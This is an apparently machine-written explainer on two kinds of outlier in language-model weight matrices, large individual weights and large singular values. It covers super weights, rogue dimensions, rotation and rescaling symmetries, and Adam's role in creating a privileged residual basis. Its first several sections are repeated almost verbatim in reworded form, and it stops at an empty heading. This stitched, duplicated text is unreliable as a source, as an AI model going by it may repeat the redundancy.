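# Large individual weights and large singular values: telling two kinds of outlier in neural network weight matrices apart

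## What the entries and the singular values of a weight matrix describe

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers by which a neural network multiplies its internal signals. Training adjusts these numbers, and afterwards most lie near zero with a roughly common spread. Researchers use the word "outlier" for two kinds of exception. A single weight, or a whole row or column, may be far larger than the rest. One of the singular values, a list of strengths that a standard factorisation computes from the whole matrix, may also be well above any that random numbers of the same spread would give. Both kinds occur in large language models, but neither implies the other. Rotating the coordinate axes in which the matrix is written changes its entries but not its singular values.

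### Where the down-projection matrix sits

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In the notation of Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, the MLP of a Llama-type model takes a normalised copy h of the stream and returns

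y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) ).

W_gate and W_up each turn h into a longer vector. SiLU applies the function x/(1 + e^(−x)) to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, giving one activation for each hidden unit of the MLP. The down-projection matrix W_down maps these activations to y, which has the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds y to the stream. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the stream has 2,048 coordinates and the MLP has 8,192 hidden units, so W_down has 2,048 rows, 8,192 columns and about 16.8 million weights.

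The entry W_down[i, j] is the amount that hidden unit j adds to coordinate i of the residual stream per unit of its activation. Column j therefore holds the weights from hidden unit j to every coordinate, and row i holds the weights from every hidden unit to coordinate i. Ferrando and colleagues write the same matrix transposed, so readers need to check the orientation before interpreting an index. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the row first and then the column. Its entry [3968, 7003] for Llama-7B therefore connects hidden unit 7003 to stream coordinate 3968, although one of the paper's figure captions swaps the words "row" and "column".

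### Singular values and rotated axes

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any real matrix W with m rows and n columns as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ.

The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the singular values. The left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, …. Each piece s_k u_k v_kᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that its entry [i, j] is a product of one number for the row and one for the column. The matrix maps an input along v_k to an output along u_k, scaled by s_k. For W_down, v_k is a pattern of activity across the hidden units and u_k is the direction in the residual stream that this pattern writes to. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector, as Vershynin explains in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic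 analysis of random matrices* (2010).

Now rotate the axes. Let P be a rotation of the output space and Q a rotation of the input space (reflections are allowed too). In the new axes the matrix is PWQᵀ, and putting the SVD into this expression gives

PWQᵀ = s₁(Pu₁)(Qv₁)ᵀ + s₂(Pu₂)(Qv₂)ᵀ + …

Rotation preserves lengths and right angles, so the vectors Pu_k and Qv_k are singular vectors of the new matrix, which has the same singular values as the old one. Each entry of the new matrix, however, is a weighted sum of the old entries, and a general rotation changes every entry. The sum of the squared entries stays the same because it equals the sum of the squared singular values.

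Two matrices of size 4 by 4 make the point:

```
A =  4 0 0 0        B =  1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
```

Let A = 4eeᵀ with e = (1, 0, 0, 0), and B = 4uuᵀ with u = (½, ½, ½, ½). A has a single nonzero entry, 4, while every entry of B is 1. Both matrices have 4 as their only nonzero singular value, and a rotation turns one into the other. If H has the rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1), then HAHᵀ = B. Singular values alone therefore cannot distinguish A from B, even though their entries are very different.

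A and B differ in their singular vectors. Those of A are localised, with all their length on one coordinate, while those of B are spread evenly over four. The two matrices would therefore behave differently as down-projections. If only the first hidden unit is active, with strength 1, A writes (4, 0, 0, 0) to the stream and B writes (1, 1, 1, 1). If all four are active with strength ½, A writes (2, 0, 0, 0) and B writes (2, 2, 2, 2). The difference matters in a real MLP because SiLU acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from other directions in the hidden space.

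### The noise bulk and spectral spikes

Whether a singular value of 4, or of 400, is large depends on what noise would produce. Suppose that the entries of an m by n matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the singular values of such a matrix when m and n are large. In the form that Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) use in *Small Singular Values Matter*, and for m no larger than n, the singular values fill the range from

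s₋ = σ(√n − √m) to s₊ = σ(√m + √n),

with density √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πσ²ms) in between. This range is the noise bulk, and s₊ is the bulk edge.

For a matrix of the shape of Llama-3.2-1B's down-projection, √2,048 is about 45.3 and √8,192 about 90.5, so the bulk runs from roughly 45σ to 136σ. The upper edge is sharp even though the matrix is finite. If the entries are Gaussian, then by a bound in Vershynin's tutorial, the largest singular value has less than a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the edge by more than 5σ. The largest of 16.8 million independent Gaussian entries would be between 5σ and 6σ. The upper edge is so much higher because millions of small weights add up along some direction. A single weight of 20σ would stand out clearly in a list of entries but could have no visible effect on the singular values.

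Much of the literature uses eigenvalues instead of singular values. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies WeightWatcher, an open-source program for analysing trained networks, which starts from the matrix WᵀW/N, where N is the longer side of W. Each singular value s of W gives an eigenvalue s²/N of this matrix, and the bulk edge s₊ becomes s₊²/N. Thresholds published for eigenvalues need this conversion before they can be compared with thresholds for singular values.

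A spectral spike is a singular value that lies above the bulk edge by more than the small fluctuations expected there in a finite matrix. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning built on random matrices, adds an explicit margin for these fluctuations. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) gives an example from a small three-layer image classifier. Before training, the largest squared singular value of one layer was about 3.2. After training, the bulk had about the same width, but several values lay beyond it, the largest at about 7.2.

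Staats and colleagues interpret such departures from the bulk as signs of learning. They tested this on three transformers by comparing each matrix's right singular vectors with the main directions of variation in that layer's inputs. In one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the singular vectors for the spikes of the query matrix (part of the attention block) aligned well with those directions. In another model, Pythia, the singular values of an attention-output matrix stayed within the bulk, and its singular vectors showed no notable alignment. This is decent evidence that a spike usually reflects more than chance, but it doesn't show whether the spike's singular vector is concentrated on one coordinate, as in A, or spread across all of them, as in B.

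*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the bulk edge to separate signal from noise but warns that the threshold is approximate, since trained weights are not Gaussian noise. The problem is harder when the entries have heavy tails. Martin and Mahoney explain that if the density of large entries falls off like 1/x^(1+μ) with μ below 4, the law no longer gives a bulk edge, and very large singular values appear even though the entries are independent. These singular values come only from large entries, so it would be wrong to read every one of them as a learned pattern across many weights.

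### Entrywise outliers, super weights and rogue dimensions

An entrywise outlier is defined by size alone, as a single weight far larger in absolute value than the typical weight of the same matrix. Its size is best given in units of σ, where σ now means the standard deviation of the typical entries.

A super weight, by contrast, is a single weight whose removal ruins a language model's output. When Yu and colleagues set one such weight in Llama-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity on a standard text collection, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they restored that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

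A super weight is usually large, but a search by size can miss it. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In five further models they chose the weights by magnitude, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or the search may have picked the wrong entries. Mao and colleagues traced the extreme activations in Llama-3.2-1B, one of these five, to a single column of one down-projection matrix, so I would not take the null result there as proof that the model has no super weights.

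## What the entries and the singular values of a weight matrix describe

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, called weights, that a neural network learns in training and uses to multiply its internal signals. After training, most weights in a matrix lie near zero, with roughly the same spread, but a few features may stand out. Among the entries, a single weight, or a whole row or column, may be far larger than the rest. A standard factorisation of the whole matrix also gives its singular values, which measure how strongly it scales signals in different directions, and one of these may be well above anything random numbers with the same spread would give. Researchers call both kinds of feature outliers, and both occur in large language models, but neither implies the other. Rotating the coordinate axes generally changes the entries but leaves the singular values the same.

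### Where the down-projection matrix sits

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In the notation of Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, the MLP of a Llama-type model takes a normalised copy h of the stream and returns

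y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) ).

W_gate and W_up each turn h into a longer vector. SiLU is the function x/(1 + e^(−x)), applied to each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The result is one activation for each hidden unit of the MLP. The down-projection matrix W_down maps this vector back to the width of the residual stream, giving y, which the layer adds to the stream. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the stream has 2,048 coordinates and the MLP has 8,192 hidden units, so W_down has 2,048 rows, 8,192 columns and about 16.8 million weights.

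The weight W_down[i, j] is the amount that hidden unit j adds to coordinate i of the stream per unit of its activation. Column j is the vector that hidden unit j writes to the stream, and row i holds all the weights that feed coordinate i. Ferrando and colleagues write the same matrix transposed, so the meaning of an index depends on the orientation used. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists coordinates in the order row, column. Its entry [3968, 7003] for Llama-7B connects hidden unit 7003 to stream coordinate 3968, although one of its figure captions swaps "row" and "column".

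### Singular values and rotated axes

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any real matrix W with m rows and n columns as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ.

The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the singular values. The left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, …. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, meaning its entry [i, j] is a product of one number for the row and one for the column. The matrix takes an input along v_k and returns an output along u_k, scaled by s_k. For W_down, v_k is a pattern of activity across the hidden units, and u_k is the direction in the residual stream that this pattern writes to. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector (Vershynin, *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random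 matrices*, 2010).

Now rotate the axes. Let P be a rotation of the output space and Q a rotation of the input space (either may include a reflection). In the new axes the matrix is PWQᵀ, and putting the SVD into this expression gives

PWQᵀ = s₁(Pu₁)(Qv₁)ᵀ + s₂(Pu₂)(Qv₂)ᵀ + …

Rotation preserves lengths and right angles, so the vectors Pu_k and Qv_k are still orthonormal. They are the singular vectors of the new matrix, which has the same singular values as the old one. Each entry of the new matrix is a weighted sum of the old entries, and a general rotation changes them all. The sum of the squared entries stays the same, because it equals the sum of the squared singular values.

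Two matrices of size 4 by 4 make the point:

```
A =  4 0 0 0        B =  1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
```

The 4 × 4 matrix A has a 4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, while every entry of the 4 × 4 matrix B is 1. Since A = 4eeᵀ with e = (1, 0, 0, 0) and B = 4uuᵀ with u = (½, ½, ½, ½), each has a single nonzero singular value, 4. The rotation H with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) turns A into B, since HAHᵀ = B. The two matrices therefore can't be told apart by their singular values, although someone who saw only the entries would call A extreme and B flat.

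A and B differ in their singular vectors. Those of A are localised, with all their length on one coordinate, while those of B are spread evenly over four. The two would therefore behave differently as down-projections. If only the first hidden unit is active, with strength 1, A writes (4, 0, 0, 0) to the stream and B writes (1, 1, 1, 1). If all four are active with strength ½, A writes (2, 0, 0, 0) and B writes (2, 2, 2, 2). The difference matters in a real MLP because SiLU acts on each hidden unit separately, which distinguishes the hidden units' axes from other directions in the hidden space.

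### The noise bulk and spectral spikes

Whether a singular value of 4, or of 400, is large depends on what noise would produce. Suppose that the entries of an m by n matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the singular values of such a matrix when m and n are large. In the form that Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) use in *Small Singular Values Matter*, and for m no larger than n, the singular values fill the range from

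s₋ = σ(√n − √m) to s₊ = σ(√m + √n),

with density √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πσ²ms) in between. This range is the noise bulk, and s₊ is the bulk edge.

For a matrix of the shape of Llama-3.2-1B's down-projection, √2,048 is about 45.3 and √8,192 about 90.5, so the bulk of the singular values runs from roughly 45σ to 136σ. The upper edge is sharp even though the matrix is finite. If the entries are Gaussian, the chance that the largest singular value passes this edge by more than 5σ is below one in 100,000, by a bound in Vershynin's tutorial. The largest of 16.8 million independent Gaussian entries would be between 5σ and 6σ. The upper edge is so much higher because millions of small weights add up along some direction. A single weight of 20σ would be obvious in a list of entries but could have no visible effect on the singular values.

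Much of the literature uses eigenvalues rather than singular values. WeightWatcher, an open-source program for analysing trained networks that features in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), starts from the matrix WᵀW/N, where N is the longer side of W. A singular value s of W corresponds to an eigenvalue s²/N of this matrix, and the bulk edge s₊ corresponds to s₊²/N, so readers need to convert between the two when comparing published thresholds.

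A spectral spike is a singular value that lies clearly above the bulk edge. Because this edge fluctuates slightly in finite matrices, *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning built on random matrices, adds an explicit margin. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from a small three-layer image classifier. Before training, the largest squared singular value in one layer was about 3.2. After training, the bulk had about the same width, but several squared singular values lay beyond it, the largest at about 7.2.

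Staats and colleagues take such departures from the bulk as signs of learning. They tested this idea on three transformers by comparing the right singular vectors of each matrix with the main directions of variation in that layer's inputs. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the spikes of the query matrix (part of the attention block) lined up well with those directions. In another model, Pythia, the singular values of an attention-output matrix stayed inside the bulk, and the matrix showed no notable alignment. This is decent evidence that a spike is usually more than chance, but it doesn't show whether the spike is concentrated on one coordinate, as in A, or spread across all of them, as in B.

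*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the bulk edge to separate signal from noise but treats this threshold as approximate, since trained weights are not Gaussian noise. Martin and Mahoney explain that when the entries have heavy tails, with the density of large entries falling off like 1/x^(1+μ) for μ below 4, there is no bulk edge, and very large singular values appear even when the entries are independent. In that case, the large singular values come only from large entries, so it would be wrong to read them as learned patterns across many weights.

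### Entrywise outliers, super weights and rogue dimensions

An entrywise outlier is a single weight far larger in absolute value than the typical weight of the same matrix. It is defined only by its size, which is naturally measured in units of σ, now meaning the standard deviation of the typical entries.

A super weight is a single weight whose removal ruins a language model's output. Yu and colleagues set one such weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a standard text collection, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%. When they instead kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

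A super weight is usually large, but a search by size can miss it. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights in five models at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In five other models they chose the weights by magnitude, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or the search may have picked the wrong entries. Llama-3.2-1B is one of the models searched by magnitude, and Mao and colleagues traced its extreme activations to a single column of one down-projection matrix, so the null result is weak evidence that it has no super weights.

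A rogue dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values, or the weights that write or read it, are far larger than those of other coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) introduced the term for activations. In the final layer of the 2019 language model XLNet, coordinate 667 had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The counterpart in a weight matrix is an oversized row of W_down, which writes the coordinate, or an oversized column of W_gate or W_up, which reads it. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) looked for such rows by adding up the absolute values in each row and marking the sums that lay at least three standard deviations from the mean. A single huge entry can push a row over that limit, so each marked row should be checked for one.

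### Two lines of research

These terms come from two literatures that developed separately. One concerns language models that break when a few parameters are removed. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed 48 normalisation weights at the outlier coordinates of RoBERTa, and its loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Zeroing 48 random ones left it at 2.00. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few rogue dimensions dominated measures of similarity between words but not the model's behaviour. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, then reported a handful of extreme activations in LLaMA2-7B, all at the fixed coordinates 1415 and 2533. The largest reached 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Yu and colleagues located the same model's super weight in row 2533 of a down-projection. The other literature starts with Martin and Mahoney, who compared the spectra of image networks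 with the Marchenko-Pastur law and found heavy tails in nearly every large one. Staats and colleagues later made the same comparison for transformers. Recent papers have begun to connect the two literatures. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the direction of the oversized token vectors from the leading left singular vector of a linear approximation to a layer, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the same activations to unusually large and aligned weights in one layer.

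Someone who finds something unusual in a weight matrix needs to work out whether its rows and columns stand for fixed parts of the model, such as hidden units, or whether a rotated version of the matrix would serve equally well. They also need to check whether any weight, row or column is large in units of σ, and whether any singular value lies above the bulk edge. If the matrix has both, the large singular value may come from the large weight itself or from a separate pattern across many weights. They can then test whether removing the outlier changes the model's output.

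## Choosing the axes and the scaling before measuring

Many different sets of weight matrices give a transformer exactly the same output for any given text. One set may contain a weight of 100σ while another has no comparable outlier. Some of these sets differ by a rotation of the axes, others by the scaling of particular rows and columns.

### Rotating the residual stream

Some of a transformer's matrices write to the residual stream: the embedding (which turns each token into a vector), the attention output matrices W_O and the down-projections W_down. The others read from it: the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, the MLP's W_gate and W_up, and the unembedding (which turns the final vector into predictions). Suppose we rotate the stream's coordinates by R, multiplying every writing matrix by R on the left and every reading matrix by Rᵀ on the right. The stream then carries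 Rx instead of the original vector x, and each reading matrix undoes the rotation because RᵀR is the identity. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, derives this as an exact symmetry of the whole network, provided that the same R is used for every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

Llama models apply RMSNorm between the stream and the reading matrices. It divides x by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned gain γᵢ. A rotation preserves the length of x, so it can come before or after the division. It can't be swapped with the multiplication by the gains unless the gains are all equal. Folding the gains into the reading matrices solves this problem. W_gate becomes W_gate diag(γ), the other reading matrices change in the same way, and the gains are set to 1. The rotated matrix is then W_gate diag(γ)Rᵀ. A model that shares one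 matrix between embedding and unembedding needs two copies after this step, because a gain is folded only into the unembedding. GPT-2 and other models with LayerNorm also subtract the mean of the coordinates. This subtraction is linear, so it can be folded into the writing matrices and their biases, which leaves an RMSNorm.

Folding matters even without rotation. Doubling γᵢ and halving column i of every matrix that reads from that normalisation also leaves the function unchanged, so the raw length of a column of W_gate means little without its gain. Outliers can also move from activations to parameters, where an analyst who looks only at the stream would miss them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) adds a learned scaling vector before RMSNorm in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. After this change, no single coordinate has persistently high activations, and the peak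 activation falls from 1,960 to 988. The scaling vector replaces the activation outliers, since a few large values in it can control the root mean square and so shrink the other coordinates.

In a Llama model, the output of W_down is added directly to the residual stream, so there is no gain to fold into the matrix. Some other models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. In those models, the gains γ multiply the rows of W_down, so the matrix to measure is diag(γ)W_down.

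### Hidden units and attention heads

The hidden axis of an MLP can be transformed in far fewer ways without changing the output. SiLU acts on each unit separately, so a general rotation would change the output. The units can still be reordered, because applying the same permutation to the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down leaves the output unchanged. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that each layer's MLP can have its own permutation. Reordering changes a large weight's position but not its size. An engineer can still insert a rotation Q just before W_down and cancel it with Qᵀ inside W_down, but according to *GaugeQuant* (2026) the weights cannot fully absorb Q, so the model must compute part of the rotation every time it runs.

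Attention heads allow a wider range of changes. A head's value matrix W_V produces a short vector for each token (128 numbers in Llama-7B), attention averages these vectors over tokens, and W_O maps the average back to the stream. Because nothing nonlinear acts on the 128 coordinates in between, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix M. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a lemma and concludes that a model's behaviour does not determine its individual projection matrices. If M is a rotation, the singular values of the head's W_V and W_O stay the same. A general M changes them, but the product W_O W_V keeps the same entries and singular values. Where several query heads share one value head, as in many recent models, they must also share M.

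Queries and keys would have the same freedom if only their dot product mattered. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the rule, which is to multiply the query projection by any invertible matrix and the key projection by its inverse transpose. But most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. Any change of axes must commute with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* shows that the only rotations of the axes that do so are those within each pair's own plane. A head of size 128 therefore has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for a general rotation. If one coordinate in a pair holds a large weight, rotating the pair can reduce the larger weight by at most a factor of √2, so these outliers are nearly fixed features of the model.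 Scaling a query pair by c and the matching key pair by 1/c also leaves the model's output unchanged.

### One weight of 100σ after a rotation

A down-projection in Llama-7B has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. If its 45 million entries were independent noise with standard deviation σ, except for one entry of 100σ in row i and column j, a typical column would have length √4,096 σ = 64σ. Column j would have length √(100² + 64²) σ, or about 119σ.

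A random rotation R of the residual stream turns the large entry into 100σ times column i of R, whose entries have a typical size of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. This adds about 1.6σ to each of the 4,096 entries of column j. Combined with the noise already there, the typical entry of the column is about 1.9σ. The largest would be near 7σ, while the largest of the other 45 million entries in the matrix reaches almost 6σ by chance, so the column would barely stand out in a search for large entries.

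The rotation also makes row i ordinary. Its length was √(11,008 + 100²)σ, about 145σ, against 105σ for a typical row, and after the rotation every row is close to 105σ long. Column j is still 119σ long, against 64σ for a typical column, and the singular values are unchanged. Changing the residual axes therefore preserves the lengths of columns in W_down, but not the sizes of entries or the lengths of rows. In W_gate and W_up the rows belong to hidden units, so there the lengths of rows are preserved. For a super weight such as [3968, 7003] in Llama-7B, only the first coordinate depends on the choice of residual axes. The rotated model still has a hidden unit 7003 with an unusual output, but none of its residual stream coordinates corresponds to 3968.

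### Rescalings that change the singular values

Singular values withstand rotation, but other changes that preserve the function do alter them. Write g and u for the rows of W_gate and W_up that feed one hidden unit, and d for the column of W_down that leaves it. The unit adds

SiLU(g·h) (u·h) d

to the stream. Multiply u by any nonzero number c and divide d by c, and this expression stays the same for every input h. No such change works for g, because SiLU(cz) differs from c SiLU(z). In older MLPs with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the incoming row and bias can take a positive factor c and the outgoing column 1/c.

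With c = 10, this rescaling reduces the 100σ weight to 10σ and leaves its column about 12σ long. With c = 1/10, the weight becomes 1,000σ and the column 1,187σ long. A matrix's largest singular value is at least the length of its longest column, so W_down then has a singular value of at least 1,187σ, far above the bulk edge of (64 + 105)σ = 169σ for this shape. The same function can therefore have a down-projection with or without a large spectral spike, depending on how each hidden unit's strength is split between W_up and W_down. That split has to be fixed before the singular values can describe the model and not just the matrix.

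The product of the lengths of u and d does not depend on c. With the gains already folded into u, it is reasonable to choose c for each hidden unit so that the two lengths are equal. This also minimizes the sum of the squared weights, as a penalty on squared weights tends to do during training. Without such a convention, a column of W_down can be long only because the matching row of W_up is short, so it is worth checking that row before calling the column an outlier.

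Multiplying all writing matrices by the same number is harmless. It scales the whole stream, and RMSNorm cancels the factor (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that it adds to avoid division by zero). The entries and singular values of W_down scale by the same factor as σ, so measurements in units of σ don't change.

### Why the residual axes are privileged

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training method treats differently from rotated axes. The hidden units of an MLP have one because SiLU acts on each unit separately. The residual stream, by the argument above, has almost none. If the stream axes were random, any large feature would be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each. Trained models instead have rogue dimensions, which are a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest.

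Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of unusually large activations in the residual stream of a model with 200 million parameters. The stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them had activations beyond a threshold of 6 at some point in the test text. They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for Gaussian numbers, and the coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look Gaussian. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

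They then tested the obvious possible causes. LayerNorm depends on the axes through its gains and its subtraction of the mean, so they trained a model with a single shared gain and no mean subtraction. The outliers remained. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic also depend on the axes, but when they rotated all the weights of the trained model, its loss (a measure of prediction error, about 3.02) changed by less than it does between random seeds. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a layer reads or writes. Both learned as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis near 3. The model that used one rotation throughout still had heavy tails in the axes in which its layers computed, while the model with a different rotation at each point had only small tails. The outliers seem to need many layers that work in the same axes. The remaining possible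 cause was Adam, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates).

For each weight w separately, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of g², and updates

w ← w − η m / √(v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. On the first step m and v, after the usual correction for starting at zero, equal g and g², so every weight moves by about η however large its gradient is. Suppose that two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Adam moves them by −η(1, 1). Turn the axes by 45 degrees and the gradient reads (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves by −η(1, 1), but in the original axes this is −η(1.41, 0). Plain gradient descent moves by −η(3, 1) in both cases. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove the general statement: stochastic gradient descent (SGD)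 follows the same path in any rotated axes, while Adam does so only when the coordinates change order.

Experiments since 2023 mostly support the view that Adam causes the privileged basis. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model with SGD and found no privileged basis. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated axes and rotates the update back. They compared versions of a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, most of which were modified to use a single normalisation gain and a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) that allows a head to attend to nothing.

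| Optimiser | Change from the modified model | Kurtosis of the stream | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | none | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | none | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | none | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | none | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | a gain for each coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

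The last two rows show that even without Adam, separate gains are enough to produce outliers, although Elhage and colleagues had ruled out normalisation as the cause because outliers survived without separate gains. Attention can also produce them, chiefly through the first token. In another comparison by Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax cut the average kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2 but left that of the first token at 446. Adam is thus a sufficient cause in these models but not the only one. Kaul and colleagues also found that where stream coordinate i had outlier activations, the largest weights in the model were among those acting on coordinate i, for example in row i of the output matrices of attention and MLP layers.

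Adam does train faster in the standard axes. When Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated the whole parameter space in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Adam took 16% longer to train GPT-2 and 96% longer to train an image transformer. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same output neuron did no harm. In a matrix that reads the residual stream, these are the rotations that mix stream coordinates. Adam's speed therefore seems to depend on axes other than those of the stream. This fits with Elhage and colleagues' finding that models with scrambled stream axes learned just as well.

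In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that started as the same function and differed only in a rotation of the query and key matrices inside each head. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% in relative terms. Adam also learned attention updates of higher rank than the methods that do not depend on the axes. The axes in which Adam trains a matrix can therefore change its singular values, even though rotating the matrix after training cannot.

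### Outlier channels change with the random seed

If the stream axes are special because of the optimiser, the architecture favours no coordinate over another, and chance should decide which ones become rogue. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) checked this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, using three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the token with the most extreme activations were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In their own model of 51 million parameters, the top coordinate was 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Within a run, the top coordinates are settled early in training. The eventual top three in Pythia-410m held the first three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they were the same in ten unrelated passages of text.

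Their measurements also suggest how Adam keeps such a coordinate large. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, so the rows that write a large coordinate stay large only if the gradient pushes them outward faster. The raw push was around 0.0001, well below Pythia's decay setting of 0.01. But Adam divides the gradient by √v, and v is small when the gradient is small and steady. After that division, the push was above 0.01 on the large coordinates and near zero on random ones. It is still unknown what determines which coordinates become large, so a coordinate's index carries no information across seeds, but the number and size of the outliers can be compared between models.

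### Models trained with other optimisers

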